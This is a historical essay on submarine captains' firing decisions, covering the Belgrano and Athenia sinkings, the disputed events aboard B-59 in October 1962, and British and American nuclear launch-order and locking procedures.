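The sinking of the *Belgrano* remained controversial despite all that consultation. The cruiser was heading west, away from the task force, when *Conqueror* sank it. The Argentine admiral had postponed his attack because there was too little wind to launch fully loaded aircraft, but the Royal Navy learned this only after the sinking. Thatcher maintained that the cruiser's course was irrelevant because the ship was a threat whichever way it was pointing, and Enrique Molina Pico, a former head of the Argentine navy, said in 2005 that the turn was only temporary. Critics such as the Labour MP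 Tam Dalyell suspected that ministers had wanted to undermine peace talks. Thatcher replied that the first indications of a Peruvian peace proposal reached London at 11.15 p.m., more than three hours after the attack.

Another complaint was that Argentina had not had fair notice. Britain had warned on 23 April that it would respond to threatening ships, without limiting this to any zone. But on 1 May the foreign secretary said in Washington that no further military action was envisaged except to keep the exclusion zone secure, and Britain did not give a clearer warning until 7 May. When MPs asked about the delay, The Guardian reported, the defence secretary referred them to the Foreign Office, which had already told them that rules of engagement were the Ministry of Defence's business.

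### When the message does not arrive

*Queenfish* and *Conqueror* both had trouble receiving a vital message, and each captain's orders determined what he would do without it. *Queenfish*'s captain would sink the *Awa Maru* if he missed the warning about her, whereas *Conqueror*'s would leave the *Belgrano* alone if he missed the new rules of 2 May. Neither arrangement is always safe. GCHQ's historian points out that the *Belgrano* group might have attacked the British carriers while *Conqueror*, with the enemy already in her sights, waited for permission. Anyone who writes orders for a submarine that nobody can reach, crewed or not, has to choose which of these mistakes to risk.

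Lemp's problem was different. He was not missing a message, and hearing the prize rules again would not have helped him identify the ship he was looking at. Later that month, when Raeder proposed sinking British merchant ships without warning while sparing neutrals, Dönitz objected that a submerged captain usually could not identify a ship's nationality in time. Wreford-Brown never doubted what he was following, but he needed a decision about whether Britain wanted the cruiser sunk. That decision depended on the state of diplomacy and the location of a carrier he could not see. A link to headquarters is far more useful for that sort of question than for identifying a ship in fog.

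Lack of time only partly explains these sinkings. None of the three ships was attacking the submarine that sank her. Lemp could have followed the *Athenia* for longer, and Loughlin could probably have tracked his contact by radar while he checked the messages. Both would have risked losing what they took for a warship, and they fired while they had a good shot.

Isolation did not generally make captains reckless. Late in May, Northwood told *Conqueror* that an Argentine destroyer was moving north inside territorial waters, where Wreford-Brown was not allowed to attack. He took the submarine into the Gulf of San Matías, hoping the destroyer would cut the corner and leave territorial waters. He never found it, and left on 7 June. He had shown the kind of initiative King wanted from his officers in 1941, while staying within his orders.

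The captains' treatment afterwards depended heavily on what their governments needed. Dönitz put Lemp under cabin arrest but thought that a court martial would only acquit him and bring "unnecessary publicity". Lemp returned to sea, won a Knight's Cross in 1940 and died the following year. Loughlin's government had broken a promise to an enemy that held thousands of its people, and it put him on trial, although he later rose to rear admiral. Wreford-Brown received the Distinguished Service Order. He said the navy had spent thirteen years preparing him and "it would have been regarded as extremely dreary if I had fouled it up".

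### Mistakes that nobody counted

These stories are a poor basis for estimating an error rate, because people remember them for the many deaths or the long dispute that followed, and most attacks led to neither. In January 1945 Loughlin led three submarines against a convoy off Taiwan. They sank three ships and damaged several more, and the attack takes up a few lines in ibiblio's *USN Chron 1945*. American submarines sank more than a thousand merchant ships in that war. The *Awa Maru* alone is a very small fraction of that total, but nobody knows how many of the other sinkings were also mistakes.

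Navies hid some captains' errors. The officer who had the *Athenia* removed from U-30's log remembered one other such deletion, after a U-boat torpedoed a German merchant ship on her way home from Japan. In other cases, it is unclear whether the captain made an error. American submarines sank ships that were Japanese freighters, as they appeared to be, but had Allied prisoners in their holds. Japanese lists of prisoners often came late and incomplete, if they came at all, according to Prologue Magazine, which the US National Archives publishes. Intercepted messages sometimes helped, but acting on them could show Japan that the Americans were reading its codes.

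Decisions not to fire are even harder to count, because they leave no wreck and no survivors to question, whether the captain wrongly let an enemy go or rightly spared a neutral. To measure how often captains erred, a historian would need to know about all the ships they watched and left alone. When a log mentions such a ship, it usually records only the captain's opinion of what it was.

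## What happened aboard B-59 in October 1962?

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Sargasso Sea. B-59 had a nuclear torpedo aboard and did not fire it. Decisions not to fire usually leave little evidence, but several men have described this one. The men who were in the brigade disagree about whether the captain, Valentin Savitsky, gave any order to fire the torpedo, and about whether the boat was under water or on the surface at the time. In the popular story, Savitsky wanted to fire and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, stopped him. That version can be used to argue either for or against leaving such decisions to the officers on the spot, since one officer wanted to fire and another prevented it.

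### Four boats for Cuba

B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that left the Soviet far north on 1 October for a new base at Mariel, near Havana. Each carried 21 ordinary torpedoes and one with a nuclear warhead, according to USSR Northern Fleet Headquarters' *About participation of submarines* (1962), written about two months after the crisis. The warhead's yield was about 15 kilotons, close to that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy did not know that the boats had nuclear weapons (Burr and Blanton, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 2002).

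On 22 October President Kennedy announced that the United States had found Soviet missiles in Cuba and would blockade the island. The next day Moscow told the four captains to stop short of Cuba and patrol small areas of open sea. According to Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, they took their orders directly from naval headquarters in Moscow instead of from their own fleet, which was unusual.

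A diesel submarine runs on batteries under water. To recharge them it has to run its engines, which need air, so it must surface or raise a breathing tube called a snorkel. American aircraft kept forcing B-59 down before it had finished recharging, and by 27 October its batteries were nearly flat. The boats had no air conditioning, and the sea around them was nearly 30 °C. Dubivko, who commanded B-36, wrote in his memoir *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* that men in the machinery compartments often fainted 15 or 20 minutes into a shift. Each man had about a cup of water a day, and almost everyone had infected rashes.

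Moscow broadcast to the boats at midnight Moscow time, which was four in the afternoon where they were. To listen, a captain had to raise an antenna in daylight, and at least one asked for a different hour without success. An American aircraft confirmed B-59's position at 3.51 p.m. on 26 October, and a destroyer found the boat by sonar at 4.15 p.m. the next day. These times come from Komarov (2022), *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* (Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis), a Russian history that draws on the American ships' logs. They suggest but do not prove that B-59 was detected because it came up to listen.

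Headquarters told the captains very little about the crisis, so they pieced it together from American radio. Dubivko's listeners heard that Kennedy had announced a blockade and warned of thermonuclear war, and that the Americans were setting up camps in Florida for Russian prisoners. A captain who had only such bulletins, and then heard explosions, could reasonably wonder whether the war had started.

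### A signal made of explosions

The American ships had orders to make the submarines surface and identify themselves without attacking them. No agreed international signal existed for this, so the US Navy invented one. A ship would drop four or five practice depth charges, each about the size of a hand grenade, and a submarine that heard them was supposed to surface on an easterly course. The American notice called them "harmless explosive sound signals". When Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, explained the procedure to President Kennedy and his advisers on 24 October, Kennedy put his hand to his face and closed his fist. His brother Robert, the attorney general, noted that those few minutes seemed to worry the president more than any others.

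The signal could work only if the captain who heard it knew what it meant. Washington sent the notice to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the captains later said that they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Drent believes that Savitsky had received it, citing *October Fury* (2002) by Peter Huchthausen, who had served in one of the American destroyers. Huchthausen wrote that Moscow passed the notice on in its submarine broadcast of 25 October. Komarov points out that when B-59 surfaced, it was heading due east at five knots, as the notice asked, but he can't rule out a coincidence. East was also roughly the direction of home, so the course is weak evidence that Savitsky had received the notice.

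Even a captain who knew about signalling charges might not have recognised them. Aboard B-130, the communications officer, A. G. Cheprasov, knew that such charges existed but had never heard one go off at sea. The crew went to action stations and listened. If these were real depth charges, the crew would have to fight. They counted 167 explosions and noticed that all were weak. Some charges landed on the hull without doing serious damage. The crew concluded that the Americans were only trying to make them surface. A crew that had to decide after the first five explosions could not have worked this out.

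According to Komarov's timetable, the destroyer *Beale* dropped five charges near B-59 at 4.59 p.m. on 27 October. By 5.33 p.m. two more destroyers had done the same, bringing the total to at least fifteen. All three ships had their anti-submarine weapons ready for immediate use until 5.53 p.m. Komarov infers that their captains knew a submarine might mistake the charges for an attack and fire back.

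Some of the explosions may also have been closer than the notice promised. John Peterson, who served as a lieutenant on the *Beale*, told a conference in Havana in 2002 that his crew resented having to use practice charges. They put hand grenades inside toilet-roll tubes, which kept the grenades from going off until the cardboard fell apart deep in the water, near the submarine's hull.

### What Savitsky was allowed to do

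Savitsky had some discretion over his conventional torpedoes. Arkhipov's *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997) quotes the captains' battle instructions, which allowed a captain to use conventional weapons if the head of the navy ordered it or if his boat came under armed attack. Arkhipov added that the decision therefore depended on whether the captain took a burst of aircraft fire for an armed attack. Nikolai Shumkov, the captain of B-130, remembered a stricter rule, under which even a conventional torpedo needed an order from the head of the navy. Arkhipov's version is probably more reliable, because he gave the number of the paragraph he quoted.

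Shumkov said in 2002 that only the minister of defence could give permission to fire the nuclear torpedo. Drent reports that the journalist Mozgovoi gave the same rule in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), a book based on interviews with veterans of the submarine force. Under this system of positive control, Shumkov said, Moscow would tell the boat to listen continuously, and the captain would come to periscope depth and keep his antennas above water. The captain could fire only after a cipher clerk had decoded the order and the political officer had checked it.

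Others say that the captains also received spoken instructions that were much looser. According to the National Security Archive in 2012, superiors told them to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, above or below the waterline. In Huchthausen's book, admirals tell the captains before they sail that they may use it if the Americans attack them, even without word from Moscow, but one captain later opens sealed orders that require Moscow's permission. Drent finds Huchthausen's version less credible than Mozgovoi's, partly because Huchthausen invented the dialogue in which the admirals give these instructions.

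Nobody can check a spoken instruction sixty years later. If the captains did hear one, an admiral had told them they could make a decision that their written orders did not allow them to make. That would have been dangerous, because an angry or frightened captain could have followed whichever instruction he preferred.

Even the looser instruction did not cover what happened on 27 October, because nobody claims that the Americans holed B-59. Savitsky therefore had no authority to fire the nuclear torpedo under any reported version of his orders except Huchthausen's, and under that version only if the signalling charges counted as an attack. The National Security Archive (2022) remarks that in a war a captain could certainly use his weapons. The written rule, though, required the minister's permission to fire the nuclear torpedo even in a war.

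Whether he had the capability is less clear. A special officer sailed with each nuclear torpedo. In a story that Huchthausen tells and Burr and Blanton repeat, B-130's captain, Shumkov, ordered his torpedoes made ready, including the nuclear one, to impress his political officer. The special officer warned him that it could not be armed without permission from headquarters. The officer may have meant that the rules forbade it or that some device prevented it. None of the crew members' accounts mentions a lock that needed a code from Moscow.

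### Orlov's account

The story became public through Vadim Orlov. In 1962 he was a 25-year-old senior lieutenant aboard B-59, in charge of nine men who listened to American radio traffic. His fullest account is *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, which Mozgovoi published.

In Orlov's account, the danger came while the submarine was under water. He said the explosions were like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hammered on it. Only the emergency lights worked. The temperature was 45 to 50 °C in most compartments and reached 60 °C in the engine compartment, and the air was so full of carbon dioxide that men on watch fainted one after another. This went on for about four hours. Then an explosion much stronger than the rest went off, and the men thought it was the end.

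Savitsky was exhausted and could not reach Moscow. According to Orlov, he lost his temper, sent for the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready. He shouted that the war might already have begun above them, and added, "We will die, but we will sink them all." He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface, so in Orlov's account the danger had passed before anyone opened a hatch.

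### On the conning tower

Other members of the brigade say the dangerous moment came a little later, on the conning tower, the raised structure from which officers steer a submarine on the surface and which they reach by climbing a ladder through a narrow shaft.

B-59 surfaced in darkness, at either 8.24 p.m. or shortly before 8.52 p.m., according to differing entries in the destroyers' logs. Savitsky, Arkhipov and a signaller climbed to the bridge. Arkhipov told the 1997 conference that American aircraft flew 20 or 30 metres above them, switched on searchlights that hurt their eyes, and fired their cannon. He said a captain might then have instinctively ordered an "emergency dive". Once the boat was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or past it, and everyone would have assumed that war had begun. But he said the light had left Savitsky unable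 to give any orders. By the time Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the aircraft were firing to one side.

Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded B-4, went further in a July 2012 interview with the historian Svetlana Savranskaya. He said that Savitsky did order a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo to be made ready because he thought the war had started. Savitsky could not get down the ladder quickly because the signaller and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

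B-59's torpedo officer, Anatoly Leonenko, left the most detailed account, which Komarov reprints. Before the boat surfaced, Savitsky sent him aft to prepare the stern tubes, which held ordinary homing torpedoes for self-defence. The men there hesitated, and a petty officer named Kalita objected that this meant war and that they ought to be at home, where their fiancées were waiting. Leonenko swore at them, they did the work, and he went back to the control room. After the boat had surfaced and the shooting began, Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare tube 1, which held the nuclear torpedo, and tube 2. The signaller got stuck in the shaft with his lamp, which delayed Savitsky because a captain always leaves the bridge last. Arkhipov noticed that an American ship was calling them by signal light and cancelled the dive. B-59 signalled that it was a Soviet ship and that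 the Americans should stop their provocation.

The American aircraft were probably taking photographs rather than firing, though to the men on the bridge it looked and sounded like gunfire. The Northern Fleet reported twelve passes and about 300 shots. Drent rejects a similar claim that Mozgovoi heard from veterans, because the carrier aircraft involved, Trackers, had no machine guns. Huchthausen blames another type of aircraft, which dropped small incendiary devices, apparently to set off its camera. He adds that the captain of the destroyer *Cony* apologised to the submarine by signal lamp. Komarov finds the incendiary explanation absurd and asks why anyone would need 300 such devices. But 300 devices over twelve passes is about 25 a pass, which seems plausible for a run of photographs at night, and the *Beale*'s log records that an aircraft began lighting up and photographing the submarine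 at 8.52 p.m.

### Who was in a position to know

Both accounts could be true, since Savitsky might have lost his nerve twice in one evening. It seems more likely that the men who described an order to ready the nuclear torpedo shifted or merged some details in memory, because none of them was well placed to see everything that happened.

| Witness | Where he was | When he spoke | What he described |
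|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard B-59, leading the radio listeners | To a journalist by 1995; at greater length in 2002 | Order for the nuclear torpedo, under water |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | 1997 | Searchlights and gunfire; a dive that could have happened |
| Shumkov | Aboard B-130 | 2002 | No such order on any boat |
| Ketov | Aboard B-4 | 2012 | Order to dive and ready the nuclear torpedo, on the tower |
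| Leonenko | In B-59's control room | In later memoirs | Stern tubes readied before surfacing, then an order for tubes 1 and 2 |

Orlov was aboard, but Shumkov and Komarov doubt that he was close enough to Savitsky to hear what he says he heard. Orlov also claims to have been on the bridge just after B-59 surfaced. Komarov doubts this too, because Orlov, as head of the radio listeners, had no reason to be there then. If Orlov was there, his account counts against the conning-tower story, since he describes the searchlights and the signals to the Americans but no order to dive.

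Leonenko's account weakens Orlov's. Leonenko ran the torpedo department, and the only order he remembers from before the boat surfaced was for ordinary torpedoes at the stern. Orlov may have heard about that order and mistaken it for one about the nuclear torpedo. But Leonenko's account is also open to doubt, because he reports Savitsky's orders word for word even though he says the shooting drowned out speech between the bridge and the control room.

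Arkhipov was the only one of these men on the tower, and he had a strong reason to play the episode down. He opened his talk by attacking the 1995 newspaper article based on Orlov's story, which he thought was part of a plan to disgrace Soviet commanders and destroy the armed forces. He mentioned the nuclear torpedo only when giving the article's headline, and he left out his own part. The National Security Archive reads the talk as an implicit confirmation that something serious happened. That may be right, since he did not need to explain how easily a captain could have dived and started a war if he only wanted to deny the story. But his statement that Savitsky "physically could not give any orders" contradicts Ketov and Leonenko if taken literally.

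Age also affected his memory. He remembered surfacing at dawn, surrounded by nine destroyers. According to the logs, the boat surfaced in the evening, and Komarov finds that there were never nine destroyers around it.

Ketov was in another submarine, so his account is second-hand. It closely matches Leonenko's, including the detail of the signaller in the shaft, and the two may share a source. Ketov may also have changed his mind, since in 2002 Burr and Blanton reported that the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. By 2012 the story was famous, and people could discuss it without revealing a secret.

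Savitsky never gave his own account. He had died by the time of the 1997 conference and was the only one of the brigade's captains who left no memoir. His widow told Komarov that he and Arkhipov had disagreed about what happened, but Komarov does not record what they disagreed on. Documents are unlikely to settle the matter. The crew wrote everything down in pencil in a rough log, which the navy later routinely destroyed. Komarov doubts that Savitsky would have let anyone copy a rule-breaking order into the permanent log. The Northern Fleet's report describes the aircraft and searchlights over B-59 but mentions no order about a torpedo. The captains' own draft report, from December 1962, doesn't mention one either. The National Security Archive takes this omission as a sign that the captains meant to keep the incident secret, but they would also have left it out if it had never happened.

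Savitsky probably ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the bow tubes. Leonenko's account is specific, and the order was natural for a captain who thought an aircraft was shooting at him. It is much less certain that he was thinking of the nuclear torpedo, because he asked for tubes 1 and 2, and only one of them held it.

### Did three officers have to agree?

Many popular accounts say that firing the torpedo required the consent of several officers and that Arkhipov alone refused. In a typical version, The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) says that Maslennikov agreed with Savitsky and that their approval would normally have been enough, but that Arkhipov's consent was also needed because he happened to be aboard.

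Orlov's account, the ultimate source of such stories, does not describe a vote. He wrote that Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov and then decided to surface. He did not say that Maslennikov wanted to fire or that Arkhipov refused, and he mentioned no rule that gave either of them a veto. Leonenko did not describe a vote either. In his account of the scene on the tower, Arkhipov saw the signal light and cancelled the dive, and there is no mention of Maslennikov.

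The claim has some support. Savranskaya said in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm an order from Savitsky before the crew could launch. But nobody has published a written rule requiring this, and the claim fits poorly with Shumkov and Mozgovoi's account that only the minister of defence could release the weapon. Under that rule, the officers aboard had nothing to vote on. Perhaps the story grew out of the political officer's duty, which Shumkov said was to check the decoded order from Moscow. That duty would have had Maslennikov verify the minister's order, but it would not have let the three officers authorise a launch themselves.

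Arkhipov's influence did not depend on such a rule. He was chief of staff of the brigade and the senior officer aboard, although he and Savitsky held the same rank. They were a year apart in age, had gone to the same naval college in Vladivostok, and knew each other well. In 1959 Arkhipov had handed over command of another submarine to Savitsky. A captain who has lost his temper may listen more readily to a senior colleague he knows well than to a junior officer with a formal veto.

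Popular accounts also trace Arkhipov's standing to his service on the nuclear submarine K-19, which had a serious reactor accident while he was aboard in 1961. He supposedly backed its captain against part of the crew, but Komarov looked for reliable evidence of this and found none.

### How close was it?

Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, told reporters in Havana in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Twenty years later the archive still held that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo. Savranskaya (2005) argued in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that poor communications and failing equipment might have led captains to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

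The study that Blanton edited with William Burr in the same month as his remark is more cautious. They thought Soviet captains were highly disciplined and unlikely to use a nuclear weapon on purpose, and that an accident was the greater danger. Orlov agreed when Savranskaya interviewed him that October. Joseph Bouchard, an American naval captain who had written a study of the crisis at sea, also agreed, and pointed out that an American frigate had launched a torpedo by mistake in 1983, in far easier conditions.

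Shumkov denied the story, saying that no captain could have decided such a thing alone and that nothing of the kind happened on any boat. Komarov believes that Savitsky may have shouted the order in the heat of the moment and that Arkhipov calmed things down, but he regards much of the Western interest in the torpedo as speculation and propaganda.

Shumkov's argument from discipline is weaker than it sounds, because Soviet officers under pressure did sometimes fire without permission. Earlier that day, a Soviet general in Cuba had an American U-2 spy plane shot down without an order from Moscow, and the pilot died. If Huchthausen's story about B-130 is true, Shumkov himself had readied a nuclear torpedo without permission, though he told his officers he would never fire it, because the explosion would destroy their own boat too.

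A better reason for doubt is that several steps remained between an order to prepare a tube and a launch. When Leonenko readied the stern tubes, he left them dry until the next command. After Savitsky shouted, the boat still had to dive, and the crew had to hear the order, flood the tube and aim at a target. The special officer had to do his part, and Savitsky had to give the final command. The carrier *Randolph*, the obvious target, was about 13 miles away during the hunt, beyond the torpedo's range of 19 kilometres. The destroyers were within 3,000 yards when B-59 surfaced, so close that firing at them might well have destroyed B-59 too.

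Each of these steps gave someone time to reconsider, but the first, the dive, would also have removed the best evidence that the Americans were not attacking. On the surface, Arkhipov could see a ship's signal light and where the aircraft were firing. Under water, the crew would have had only sonar and the sound of more explosions. If the destroyers had gone back to dropping signalling charges, their standard way of asking a submerged boat to surface, Savitsky would probably have taken the charges as proof that he was right.

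Carl Seiberlich, a retired American admiral, told Burr that the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons, and the American carriers had nuclear depth charges aboard. A launch on 27 October was perhaps never likely, but it is still fair to call the evening dangerous, because even a small chance of a nuclear exchange was a large risk to take to identify a submarine.

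### What made it dangerous, and what stopped it

Most of the danger came from signals that the Americans and the submarine's crew understood differently. The destroyers dropped charges to request that the submarine surface. The aircraft were probably taking photographs. Neither side intended to attack, but each could easily have believed that the other did. In Huchthausen's account, when the officers of the *Cony* could see again after the flashes, they discovered that the submarine had turned its bow tubes towards them. Komarov dismisses this as nonsense, because B-59 could also fire from its stern and had no need to point its bow tubes at anyone.

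Contact with Moscow might have helped, because headquarters could have told Savitsky that no war had begun and explained what the charges meant, if it had not already done so. But it would not have told him whether an aircraft a few dozen metres away was firing at him, and he needed somebody beside him who could see that.

Exhaustion made misreadings more likely. Savitsky had been awake for much of the long hunt for his submarine, in foul air and great heat. He also hardly knew his crew, having taken over B-59 just before it sailed, after the navy removed its previous captain. No account suggests that he was reckless by temperament. The navy later gave him command of a new missile submarine, which may mean it did not consider him reckless, though it might never have learned what happened aboard B-59.

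Arkhipov's presence was partly luck. He was aboard because the brigade was moving to Cuba and its staff travelled in the submarines, not because anyone had assigned him to watch over a torpedo. But Komarov thinks Arkhipov chose B-59 deliberately, because he knew Savitsky. Dubivko, another of the captains, was so experienced that he sailed without a senior officer. It seems that the navy, or Arkhipov himself, chose to have a senior officer sail with Savitsky, the newest captain.

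If Leonenko and Ketov are right, a blocked ladder held Savitsky on the bridge for a few seconds, long enough for Arkhipov to notice the signal light. The delay was pure luck, since no procedure provided for it and a nimbler signaller would have prevented it. It is also unclear what a machine in Savitsky's place would have done with those seconds.

After the exchange of signals, the evening grew calmer. B-59 stayed on the surface for almost two days to recharge its batteries, with destroyers alongside. Orlov and Leonenko both remembered a band playing boogie-woogie on an American deck and a Soviet officer being sent below for moving to the rhythm. On 29 October, Savitsky dived without warning and escaped.

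In January 1963 Marshal Andrei Grechko, the first deputy defence minister, called the captains to a meeting in Moscow and told them they had disgraced Russia by letting the Americans find them. Ketov recalled that the generals asked why they had not fired on the American ships and, when the captains said they had no order, asked whether they could not have worked it out for themselves. But Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the navy, wrote on the commission's report that the captain on the spot could see best how to act, and that nobody should punish the captains.

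## How does a missile submarine receive and carry out a launch order?

Britain and the United States have left the captain of a ballistic missile submarine out of the decision to fire, because the captain can't see the target, which may be thousands of miles away, and may know little about why anyone would want to hit it. Such a captain lacks the close view that, in Admiral Gorshkov's opinion, made the captain on the spot the best judge of how to act. The crew waits for a firing message, checks that it is genuine and carries it out. Britain provides separately for the case in which an attack has destroyed the government.

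### From the prime minister to the boat

Gower, who worked on the British system until 2014, has described it as far as the secrecy laws allow. Only the prime minister may order a launch, but in a crisis he or she can name deputies to make that decision if the prime minister is killed. A few ministers and officials advise, but the armed forces have a formal say only on whether an option is practicable. Gower thinks this sets Britain apart from every other nuclear state.

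Since 1994, the missiles on British patrol submarines have had no preset targets. The submarine on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire. In a crisis, the prime minister can shorten that notice and send the submarine targets. These changes need not alarm anyone, because a submarine is always at sea.

If the prime minister decides to launch, officials draft a message for the chosen option. It contains the date and time of launch, any other constraints, and designators that identify the targets to the boat's weapon system. The prime minister gives the order from one of several secure sites in and around London, the main one deep beneath the Ministry of Defence. Officers encode the message in the prime minister's presence with two separate sets of cryptographic material. From then on, two specially cleared people handle it together at every stage.

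The message goes out by several routes, at least one of which should survive a devastating attack on the country. The submarine does not transmit an acknowledgement. Two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate the message and decode it with two sets of material that match those used in London. The captain then takes the submarine to a place where it can launch undetected, brings it to the right depth and waits for the ordered time.

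When the prime minister, Keir Starmer, visited the submarine *Vanguard* in March 2025, the crew ran a launch drill for him. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the captain ordered "Set condition 1SQ", which readies the missiles, and explained how the boat has to manoeuvre. Starmer also saw where the crew keep the launch key.

At the ordered time, gas pushes each missile out of its tube and through the surface, where its motor ignites. After that, nobody can redirect or destroy the missile. A cancelling message would work only if it reached the boat before the launch, and nobody in London could be sure that it had. Officials would therefore advise a prime minister with any doubts to hold back the firing message until the last safe moment.

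### The American order

In the United States only the president can order a launch. The president carries a card with a code, but the code only proves to a military command centre that the caller is the president, according to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025). The command centre then turns the order into an *emergency action message* of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes to authenticate the order and codes to unlock the weapons. The message could go out within a minute of the president's order.

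Aboard the submarine, officers take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. The captain and the executive officer, who is second-in-command, open a safe to get the fire-control key. A launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrived.

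John Weinstein, who worked on nuclear forces for the navy, gave more detail about the keys around 1988, when he summarised a 1986 navy memo in the journal of the Naval Submarine League. Only a two-person team could get at the keys to the fire-control system. The captain alone held the key to the launchers, and the weapons officer controlled the firing key. A two-person team authenticated the message. The captain and executive officer each checked it independently, and each also had to authorise the launch separately, in a set form of words.

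The firing key is a hand-held trigger. *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war* (Sagalyn, 2015) describes a drill aboard the submarine *Pennsylvania* in which the weapons officer held a black trigger that looked like a joystick, rather than the red one used for real launches.

Weinstein was more hopeful than Gower about cancelling a launch. He argued that a boat ordered to fire could still be "turned off", because it would very probably also receive a message cancelling the order. That may be true of a boat listening continuously, but with only about 15 minutes between order and launch, there would be little time for anyone to change their mind.

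Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based American missiles. The missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys, even if the other three refuse. No other crew can override a submarine's officers in this way. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer independently has a one per cent chance of refusing a genuine order. A submarine that needs four officers to cooperate would then fail to launch about 4 per cent of the time, while a missile squadron would fail less than once in a million. But an unauthorised launch from the submarine would need those particular four officers, whereas any two of the five crews could launch the squadron's missiles.

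### Authentication and locks

A crew uses authentication to check that a launch order is genuine, but a crew that had decided to launch without an order could skip this check. A permissive action link stops that crew, because they can't launch without a code held by someone ashore. American submarines now have both safeguards, while British submarines rely on authentication.

American boats were once in much the same position. The safeguards Weinstein listed included careful screening of personnel, keys held by different people aboard and independent checks of the order, but not a code from ashore that the equipment needed in order to work. He also quoted a 1984 memo in which the chief of naval operations wrote that no captain was "empowered" to arm and fire nuclear weapons without authorisation from the president or a successor. A crew acting together was still capable of firing them without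 that authorisation.

This changed after a review that the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, commissioned at the end of the Cold War. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, chaired the committee, which reported in 1992. Most of the report is still secret, but NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes the public parts. Cheney asked whether the control system could both prevent unauthorised use and guarantee prompt use when the president ordered it, and whether coded control devices on nuclear weapons at sea would be desirable and feasible. The committee recommended a device that would make a launch from a missile submarine depend on a message from outside the boat.

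In September 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that all American nuclear weapons systems, including submarines, should have coded control devices by 1997 (Department of Defense, *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force*, 1994). NTI, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, found from secondary sources that the navy finished installing the devices in 1996 or 1997. The new system was fully in use by 1 October 1997.

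It is less clear what the code opens. Knight-Boyle mentions codes that unlock the missiles and warheads, and a safe that holds the fire-control key, so the message may supply the safe's combination. The lock is probably not in the missile body, because Britain draws its missiles from a shared pool in the US state of Georgia and uses them without locks.

It is also not public how long the device would hold out against a determined crew. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), part of a manual on weapon safety, defines such controls as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delay may be enough at an air base, where guards can arrive within minutes, but a submarine can be out of reach for months, and its crew maintains the launch equipment.

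### Why Britain did without

British officials have given several reasons for having no locks, some better than others. In 1966 the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, urged the defence secretary to install them. According to *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a 2007 BBC report, the Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might "act in defiance of their clear orders".

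This reply addressed only disobedience. Lemp, who sank the *Athenia*, and Loughlin, who sank the *Awa Maru*, do not seem to have meant to disobey. Each thought his target was a ship he was allowed to attack. A lock protects against honest mistakes as well as disobedience, so fitting one need not insult officers.

In 1995 a minister would not say whether Britain's new Trident submarines would have locks, replying that the government did not comment in detail on how it controlled its nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1995). By 2007 the Ministry of Defence was arguing that such locks were "not relevant" to its submarines, because a launch needed a coordinated effort by key people in a crew of 150 (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007).

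Requiring several people to carry out a launch protects against a captain who has gone mad, since the others can see that no message has arrived. It protects much less if the whole crew shares a false belief. My illustration of officers refusing independently of one another would fail in that case, because people in one submarine hear the same noises, receive the same broadcasts and usually trust the same captain.

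The strongest reason for not requiring a code is the last-resort policy, which Gower cites. If the boats needed a code, an enemy could hope to escape retaliation by striking London and the transmitters first. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) also argues that deterrence requires British boats to be able to launch without specific authorisation. James Acton, who wrote it, presumed that American boats could do so too, though the coded device should by then have ruled it out.

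AFP reported that in Russia and France, as in the United States, the country's leader must supply a secret code before officers can launch. This may oversimplify the Russian and French systems, as it does the American one, in which the president's code only establishes identity and the command centre sends the codes that unlock the weapons. There is little reliable public detail about Russian and French submarines, and even less about China's.

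### If the code never arrives

Lewis and Tertrais (2019) credit the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming the always/never problem. A lock on a missile submarine matters only when the crew has not received a proper order with its code.

| Situation | Boat with a lock | Boat without a lock |
|---|---|---|
| A few officers want to launch without an order | They can't, unless they defeat the lock | They need enough of the crew to help or be deceived |
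| The whole crew wrongly believes that it should launch | It can't, unless it defeats the lock | It can |
| An attack kills everyone who could send the code | The crew can't retaliate | The crew can, if it has instructions to |

All the results in the middle column occur because the lock can't distinguish a crew that has lost its government from one that mistakenly believes it has. A designer can't add an exception for a real catastrophe without giving the crew some way to declare one, and a mistaken crew could use that too.

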